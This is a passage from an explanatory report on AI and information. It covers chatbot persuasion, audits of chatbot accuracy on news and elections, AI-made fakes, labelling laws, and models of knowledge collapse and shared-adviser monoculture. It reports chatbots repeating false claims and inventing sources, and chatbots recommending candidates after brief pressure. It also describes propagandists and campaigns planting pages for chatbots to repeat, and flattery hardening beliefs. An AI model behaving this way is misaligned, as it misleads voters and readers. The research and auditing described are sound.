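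Many claims at once are harder to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people's sense of whether the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up. They offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases people respond to the content, but in the third, almost anything that looked like evidence would persuade them as well.

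Even in the first two cases, nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. A reader who accepts them is taking the chatbot's word, much as Hardwig's patient takes the doctor's. That can be reasonable if the source has a good record. But the patient knows she is deferring, while someone who has just read 37 claims may feel that she has weighed the evidence herself. The man who went from 49% to 99% to 10% could probably have given reasons for his belief at each stage.

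He would have had a better chance of judging them if there had been fewer. A user can ask a chatbot for its two strongest reasons and the best reason against, with a source for each, and read the sources before replying. This gives up much of the speed that let the AI beat the debaters.

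## Audits of chatbot errors and counts of AI-made misinformation

A voter who asks a chatbot for the registration deadline may get a wrong date that nobody intended, and she may also come across a fake video of a candidate without looking for it. Researchers study the first problem by auditing chatbots, and the second by counting fakes and trying to find out who saw them. Each problem needs its own evidence, because chatbots could become more accurate while fakes multiplied, or the reverse.

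### How an audit works

An auditor asks several chatbots the same questions, each in a fresh conversation, and people check the answers against facts established beforehand. The error rate is the share of answers that fail. Auditors can use questions people type into search engines to estimate roughly what ordinary users get, or questions built around known hoaxes to test how chatbots handle hard cases. They also have to decide what counts as a failure and how to treat refusals.

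How often chatbots refuse to answer can greatly affect their measured error rates. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). In 2024 the chatbots therefore repeated false claims on 18 of every 69 questions they answered, or 26%. If they had answered every question that year and made errors at the same rate, the rise would have been from 26% to 35%, about half as large. The share of false claims they correctly rejected also rose, from 51% to 65%.

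NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots gave false answers to a little over 28% of prompts in January 2026. Some prompts in NewsGuard's regular audits imitate a propagandist who wants help writing a false story, so the audits probably overstate how often honest users get false answers.

### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions based on what audiences search for, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

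They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but this doesn't mean that 45% were false. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included giving no source. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%. The last column of this table comes from the study's raw counts and leaves out misquotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
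|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest answers with serious factual errors. Bad sourcing still matters, because it stops readers from checking the answer. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a joke from a satirical programme as evidence and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

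The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A later audit by the company Forum AI found inaccuracies in 44% of answers on breaking news and 26% of those on lasting topics, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

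The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for audiences and want governments to regulate the assistants. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one of the four over another, but they could still have graded all four too harshly. The study also did not compare the assistants with people who looked up the same questions in a search engine.

The BBC had run a smaller audit earlier, and in its own results the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two audits. When the EBU (2025) announced the larger study, it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. The 45% figure therefore describes products that are now a year and a half old, including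 a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

A newer test did include search engines. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot corrected the premise.

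Overall, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than search engines did. The comparison was generous to the search engines, which were counted as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, even though someone could have clicked a false link when a better one was available. AI summaries above the search results did worse than chatbots or ordinary links, though Google's did better than Bing's.

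Some of the chatbots' failures contained useful warnings. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It mentioned six paragraphs into its answer that it could find no official confirmation. This would have made a patient reader suspicious, but someone who read only the first paragraph would have believed the false claim and thought a respectable magazine had reported it.

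Google objected that questions like these are rare. They were also all in English, and an English-language audit would miss differences in how models answer in other languages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom, presumably because models learn each language partly from what the press there can print.

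### Wrong dates for voters

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

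Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product answered about the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In that case, the overall figure gives Claude as much weight as ChatGPT, which has far more users, so actual voters may have received a smaller share of such answers.

*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes several companies' replies to NPR's story on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had compared this interface with the website and got similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about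 elections.

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All of them refused at first, but after two or three more messages, including one in which the user claimed to be "in a hurry", four listed candidates for a liberal and for a conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response. The objection is fair if the question is how common such answers are, but NPR applied only mild pressure. BBC Wales got a similar result when it tested five chatbots before the Welsh election in May 2026. According to CARE (2026), a campaign group, all five described the new voting system accurately and eventually recommended a party.

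Questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Refusing is safer than inventing a deadline, but the voter still has to find the deadline somewhere else.

### How many people ask

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across the countries it surveys use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source. Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa and Latin America, where the EBU study had no participants.

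Many more people see AI answers in search results than in chatbots. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of people surveyed in nine countries had seen an AI-generated answer in search results in the previous week. In NPR's test, these search answers were less reliable than the chatbot answers. Google reduces the harm somewhat by withholding its AI summaries on breaking news.

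People could catch errors by reading the sources. Across 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4%, fewer than half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original story.

In an AP-NORC poll before the midterms, 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. In another poll, reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, wanted to check facts with it. This makes errors more harmful, because someone checking a rumour may stop looking once the chatbot confirms it.

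### Planting stories where chatbots will find them

Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a lie can try to get it into the text that developers train models on, or onto the web pages that chatbots find when they search. The second route can be quick. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing a made-up article on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim.

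Researchers suspect Russia of trying this on a large scale. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone seemed to read them, so the researchers suggested that the articles might be meant for AI models.

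In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false stories 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the alarm that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reporting that in their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites. They thought the main cause of such answers was *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than successful manipulation of the models. NewsGuard's rate was probably higher largely because it asked specifically about stories the network had promoted.

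Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the explanation based on data voids. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines listed them. It also cites Morgan Wack, a researcher in Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and that fact-checking articles may help a great deal once they are in the training data. Chatbots still use propaganda. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a September 2026 finding by Reporters Without Borders that chatbots provided material from sanctioned Russian outlets. But a chatbot can cite an outlet in order to contradict it, so citation counts don't measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods.

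The dispute is partly about intentions, which matter little to the person who gets the false answer. Planting a story about the war in Ukraine is hard because thousands of reporters have covered it. But a candidate for county clerk may have been written about only by an opponent, and a clinic with a dozen patients only by its owner. Bot Mutiny reports that American political campaigns are already writing pages for chatbots to repeat.

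### How much AI-made material there is

The other question is how much AI-made falsehood reaches people who didn't ask for it. Counting AI-written pages only partly answers this, because most of them aren't meant to deceive anyone. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and 2025. By late 2024, about half of new articles appeared to be mainly AI-written, and the share then levelled off. But such articles made up only about 14% of those Graphite found in Google's search results.

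NewsGuard counts websites that look like news outlets but publish mostly AI-written articles with little human oversight. It had found 1,271 by May 2025 and 2,089 by that October. Some of the increase may be because its researchers got better at finding these sites, and nobody has published a matching count of the sites' readers.

Figures for fake images and video are less reliable. The British government has said that people would share eight million deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Both numbers are projections rather than counts. Fact-checkers count only the fakes that somebody notices, so a rise in their counts may reflect more fakes or people noticing more of them.

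Some AI-made fakes have reached very large audiences. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. One person may account for several views, and a view can last two seconds, but a fake can do some damage even if only a small fraction of its viewers believe it.

Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through its fact-checking system. The AI-made posts tended to come from smaller accounts than the others but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often meant as entertainment and seemed slightly less believable and less harmful.

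### Two campaigns that used ChatGPT

In October 2026 OpenAI announced it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The news site The Record reported that the Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

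The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under the invented names. The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media, but hardly anyone seemed to notice them.

In both campaigns, ChatGPT made the material easier to produce, but the operators depended on people and institutions to get it noticed. Editors published the articles, while the comments, which needed no editor, attracted little attention. However, this is OpenAI's account of campaigns it caught. A more careful operator could run a downloadable model on his own computer, where no company would see what he wrote.

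### Recent elections

Many people expected a flood of deepfakes in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held elections. Meta reported afterwards that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections, including those in India, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Pakistan, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and its fact-checkers could rate only a small fraction of posts.

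Independent evidence from India also suggests that AI-made content was rare. In 2023, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard asked WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh to donate messages from their groups. Among 1,858 messages that had gone viral, they found about two dozen, or roughly 1%, that used generative AI. The study covered private groups, many of them in rural areas, which audits of public posts can't reach.

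Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They saw no intention to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, news outlets used AI presenters to protect their journalists from government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that most of the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to make without AI.

These figures all predate the video generators of late 2025. OpenAI's Sora 2 produced videos of 16 of the 20 false claims NewsGuard tested. But better fakes don't always work. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, and she still won easily.

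### Does supply matter?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. People could already find far more false material than they had time to read. Most people read little of it, and those who read a lot tend to seek it out because it suits what they already think. The three therefore argued that producing more would change little.

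They gave similar answers to two other fears. They argued that more realistic fakes should make little difference, because crude ones already work on people who want to believe them, and other people judge a story more by its source than by its polish. They accepted that AI could tailor falsehoods to individuals, but saw little evidence that tailoring makes them much more persuasive. The later British experiments support them on tailoring, since personal information added less than half a point.

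The web data also fit the argument, since AI-written articles rose to about half of new ones but Google users saw far fewer of them. The Iranian comments also went largely unnoticed. In a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, readers who learned how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones trusted news less but visited the newspaper's website more. At least among these readers, the prospect of more fakes increased demand for a source they could rely on.

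The argument works less well in the first hours of a war, when millions of people want to see what is happening and there may be little real footage. A fake can satisfy their curiosity before anything genuine appears, even though they aren't looking for falsehoods. The shortage of true material makes the supply of fakes matter, much as a data void does for chatbots.

The argument also doesn't cover errors by AI advisers. Someone who asks a chatbot when to register to vote wants the truth and is already paying attention, so a false answer doesn't have to compete with anything else on her screen. The argument was mainly about false content in circulation, so this is a limit on it more than a refutation. But Simon's own surveys show that more people use chatbots for news now than in 2023, which makes the exception more important.

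### When real evidence looks fake

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because once the public knows about deepfakes, dishonest people can dismiss real evidence as fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to liars the *liar's dividend*. In 2023 recordings appeared to show a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu accusing members of his own party of corruption. He said they were fabricated. Experts who examined two of the clips for the magazine Rest of World judged one authentic but could not determine whether the other was.

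Doubting such a recording can be quite reasonable. By Bayes' rule,

odds of guilt after the recording = odds before × (chance of such a recording if guilty ÷ chance if innocent)

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician takes bribes, or odds of 0.25. She also thinks that if he were guilty, there would be a 10% chance of an incriminating recording surfacing. If fakes are so rare that an innocent politician would have a 0.1% chance of facing one, the recording raises her odds to 25, or a 96% chance of guilt. If fakes are common enough to raise that 0.1% to 5%, the recording raises her odds only to 0.5, or a 33% chance. Common fakes therefore make even a genuine recording much weaker evidence.

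Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about politicians' real scandals and then how the politicians responded. Politicians who claimed that the story was misinformation won back some support from people who had read about the scandal, but not from those who had seen a video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were rarer, so such claims may now be more effective against video.

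### What warnings do to true news

Warning people about fakes could backfire by making them doubt true information. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at spotting fake ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These reduced belief in false claims but also made people more doubtful of true ones.

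Such side effects matter because most news that people see is true. Suppose five of every 100 stories someone reads are false, and a warning makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe each false story and two points less likely to believe each true one. For every 100 stories she reads, she will on average believe 0.5 fewer false stories (5 × 0.1) and 1.9 fewer true ones (95 × 0.02). The warning would still be worthwhile if believing the false stories did much more harm than doubting the true ones, as it might if a false story claimed that bleach cures infections.

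Advice on recognizing good sources may avoid this problem. Altay and colleagues found that tips for spotting reliable news helped people tell true stories from false ones, partly by making them more willing to believe the true ones.

### Labels and records of origin

Governments increasingly require companies to label AI-made content. The label may be visible or a hidden signal that software can read. A *watermark* is a pattern in the image, sound or text itself. *Provenance metadata*, such as the Content Credentials standard, is a signed record attached to the file that shows how it was made and edited.

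| Place | Main rules | Start |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels on AI content that could confuse people, and hidden ones in the file | September 2025 |
| India | Platforms must label realistic synthetic media and attach provenance data where feasible | February 2026 |
| European Union | AI companies must add machine-readable marks; those who publish deepfakes must disclose them | August 2026, with extra time for marks from systems already on the market |
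| California | Large AI companies must include hidden marks and offer a free detection tool | August 2026, with duties for large platforms from 2027 |

The European rules exempt AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A California law went further by requiring large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

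Labels on AI-made content often don't reach readers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave any sign that it was not real. That year the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. Still, 24% of respondents in the survey Simon describes had noticed a label on a news item in the previous week.

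An "AI-generated" label does not mean that a claim is false. Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people believe both true and false headlines less, mainly because they assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. Patchy labelling could also make people more confident in fakes that have no label.

Many misleading posts, such as a real photograph of a 2019 flood captioned as yesterday's, would not need an AI label. A provenance record can include the date a photograph was taken, so it could expose the false date, but only if the camera created a record and every app that handled the picture kept it.

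## Models of what happens when many people consult the same few systems

If one newspaper prints the wrong date for an election, people who read another can correct it, but if nearly everyone asks the same chatbot, there may be nobody left to notice the mistake. Advice that is good for each person can therefore be bad for the group. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. For example, an applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects won't do any better with the next employer if it uses the same software.

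### 101 voters and one adviser

The simplest model is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

chance of a correct majority = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The group judges very well even though each person judges fairly poorly, because their errors mostly cancel out.

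Now suppose they all copy one adviser that is right 85% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises by 25 percentage points, which is the argument for deferring as an individual. But the majority is now right only 85% of the time, because all 101 answers are the same.

The shared adviser does better than voting if the group is small or its members know little:

| Independent voters | Each is right | Majority is right | Shared adviser is right |
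|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 85% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% | 85% |
| 101 | 52% | 66% | 85% |
| 101 | 45% | 16% | 85% |
| 11 | 60% | 75% | 85% |

The number of people who copy also matters. If five of the 101 copy the adviser, the majority is right slightly more often than before. If 21 copy it, the majority is right about 89% of the time. If 51 or more copy it, the other votes cannot change the result.

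Having more advisers can also make the majority more accurate. If the voters split evenly among three advisers, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 85% of the time, as with a single adviser.

The theorem overestimates the accuracy of groups without AI, since people who read the same newspapers also make the same mistakes. It also covers only a single vote, whereas the fears about AI concern effects over years.

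### Cheap answers from the middle

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models how a society's knowledge could shrink towards its most common ideas. For example, a historian can spend a week in an archive or read a two-paragraph AI summary, which is quick but leaves out the unusual documents.

In the model, 25 people repeatedly choose between full inquiry, a cheaper AI answer and doing nothing. The truth is a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Full inquiry draws a point from anywhere on the curve. The AI draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which leaves out more than 40% of what full inquiry could find. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 points. People earn more if their point brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so finding a neglected idea pays well. They estimate what each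 method is worth from recent results:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (latest result − old estimate)

With Peterson's usual learning rate, η = 0.05, someone who valued archive work at 10 and then saw it earn 20 would raise her estimate to 10.5. (The paper prints the bracket the other way round, which would move estimates away from the evidence and looks like a misprint.)

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is 0.09 when AI answers cost as much as full inquiry, 0.22 when they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they are 50% cheaper.

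The discount does this much damage only because of two other assumptions in the model. One is that the AI leaves out a lot. If it covers everything within two standard deviations of the centre, the discount has minimal effect. The other is that a new generation arrives every ten rounds and takes existing public knowledge to be all there is, so even its full inquiries search a narrower range. Without new generations, the tails still get thinner as people make fewer full inquiries, but the loss doesn't keep growing and knowledge doesn't collapse.

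### Good advice that removes the reason to learn

In Peterson's model, the AI gives everyone middling answers. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), knowledge can collapse even though the AI gives each person excellent advice.

The three economists distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. They assume that knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge, and that people who work on their own problems also produce a little general knowledge for everyone else. An engineer who tracks down a rare software bug mainly wants her own system to work, but her explanation may help others for years. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she has less reason to investigate, and nobody writes the explanation.

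General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be its precision, e each person's effort, I the number of people who pool what they learn, λ the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and Σ² the speed at which the world changes. Then

1 ÷ (next X) = 1 ÷ (X + λIe) + Σ²

Better AI advice reduces effort, e, which lowers the next generation's X. When X is lower, people can do less with what they learn about their own case, so they benefit less from effort and e falls again.

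Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning how sharply people cut their effort when it brings less benefit. When little general knowledge is left, a society with half as much needs only a quarter of the effort to maintain it. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. Above an elasticity of 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and if AI advice is accurate enough, every society does. Below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, but more accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge, and beyond a certain accuracy it leaves people worse off.

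An elasticity of 4 is high. If the benefit of studying fell by 10%, people would study about a third less. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the economists don't measure this elasticity. It also rejects their proposal to make AI advice deliberately less precise as politically and competitively infeasible in most cases. Their other remedy, helping people pool what they learn, is easier to accept and always helps in their model.

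Total collapse also depends on the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero. They accept that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. The assumption that AI adds nothing is more plausible for a question like how to settle a toddler at night, where the evidence comes from parents trying things.

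Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to modelling everyone in a generation as identical and generations as never overlapping. Real societies have grandmothers, who learned things before AI arrived and can pass them on. The same objection applies to the generations in Peterson's model.

Some evidence indicates that people are contributing less to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell as people turned to chatbots. This decline would matter much more if the missing questions were about new problems than if most were repeats.

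### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that feedback between people and AI could leave a whole population certain of something false. In their model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. The people keep taking their own imperfect measurements. The AI combines everyone's estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's combined estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating another estimate as equal to one's own. Beliefs never settle on the truth if

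(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

This happens because people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it came partly from them. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2, so the product of the three is 4. Each time the earliest measurements pass from the AI to the people and back, they count four times as much, so after three trips they count 64 times as much. New measurements can't outweigh them, and any early error becomes permanent. If the product were 0.5, the first trip would add a half, the second a quarter, and so on, so the early measurements would never count more than double, and new evidence would eventually correct them.

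The condition looks easy to meet because the AI adds up everybody's confidence. If the AI instead divided a total weight of 1 among its users, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (N − 1), and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves (λ₂ above 1). Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and AI's own sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

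They also ran a simulation in which 100 artificial people consulted an authority whose only information came from those people. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. But the same small language model played everyone, and nobody received new evidence, so we can conclude little about real people from this result.

Their evidence from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, is mixed. In messages about morality, politics and religion, users' ideas became less varied over time with GPT-4 but more varied with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The variety of people's messages to a chatbot is also a poor measure of the variety of their beliefs.

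*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop without the runaway confidence. In the model, people average their contacts' views with the AI's output, and the AI learns from people's current views. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly repeats beliefs it has already shaped, including any excess influence of the majority, so no way of weighting people's views reliably improves on having no AI. Slower updating makes improvement possible. Separate systems for different communities or topics reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system worsens it on at least one topic.

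The loop can also run without retraining, because many chatbots search the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them herself. Another chatbot may find the article and repeat the list, and a detector of AI-written text would not flag the article because a person wrote it.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of *Rogers' paradox*, in which copying is easier than learning firsthand but leaves a population no better off on average because copied knowledge becomes outdated. The paradox disappears if people learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. That requires them to notice the failure, which is often hard with personal advice.

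### Do different systems make the same mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always moved together. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

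effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. On these figures, someone who checks ChatGPT's forecast against Claude and Gemini gains very little.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two people who said "about 50%" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they answered independently. Jo (2026) makes a similar point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* about hard questions, which many models get wrong simply because they are hard. The human figures also come from different questions, so they aren't directly comparable.

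Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one copy got alone.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT came out. Human forecasts did move towards what the models would have predicted, but this could be because both moved towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, so it does not cover the years since.

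### Are people becoming more alike?

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites several experiments in which AI improved individual work but made people's work more similar. In one, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories resembled one another more.

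People who use the same model may write alike without thinking alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became less varied when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback, but not with one that lacked this training. The drop in variety came mainly from the model's sentences, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

Writing with an AI assistant can also shift people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favoured one side. In a later survey, the participants' own views leaned towards that side. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that words typical of chatbots have become more common in academic writing and even in podcasts. Some podcasters may be reading AI-written scripts, though, and people can pick up a chatbot's words without adopting the beliefs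 it expresses.

Peterson's key assumption is that AI leaves out rare ideas. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* by collecting 70 million claims from 27 models on 155 topics. They measured variety as the equivalent number of equally common claims. Four equally common claims count as 4, but if one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. By this measure, variety has generally risen over three years, but every system offered less than the top 40 Google results. Models offered more variety when they could search the web, and larger models offered less than smaller ones.

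But few people read 40 search results. If most read only the first, a search engine could make people as alike as a chatbot would.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) also found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent paper on sameness and found that much of the sameness it reported came from comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Some sameness remained after a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Peterson's assumption is therefore partly right, but the AI in the model probably gives a narrower range of answers than a current chatbot does when its user asks for unusual ones.

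### Why beliefs might not merge

AI can also expose people to a wider range of views. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that it can give people access to expertise they couldn't otherwise afford and suggest alternatives they wouldn't have considered. A woman whose whole family thinks divorce is shameful may first hear a different view from a chatbot.

Personalisation could push people's beliefs further apart. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, expect AI to standardise how people frame arguments while hardening the different beliefs they already hold. Tailored arguments did little better than generic ones in the persuasion experiments, but flattery could also harden beliefs. An adviser that agreed with each of the 101 voters would leave their votes, and the 98%, unchanged, but would make the losing side surer that the majority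 was wrong.

Competition may also preserve some variety. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that models reflect their creators' ideologies, so rival systems may express different values even if they make the same factual errors. They also accept that companies have a reason to build models that produce more varied ideas for scientific research, but they expect companies to have less reason to do so for everyday conversations, law and government.

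### Data that would decide between them

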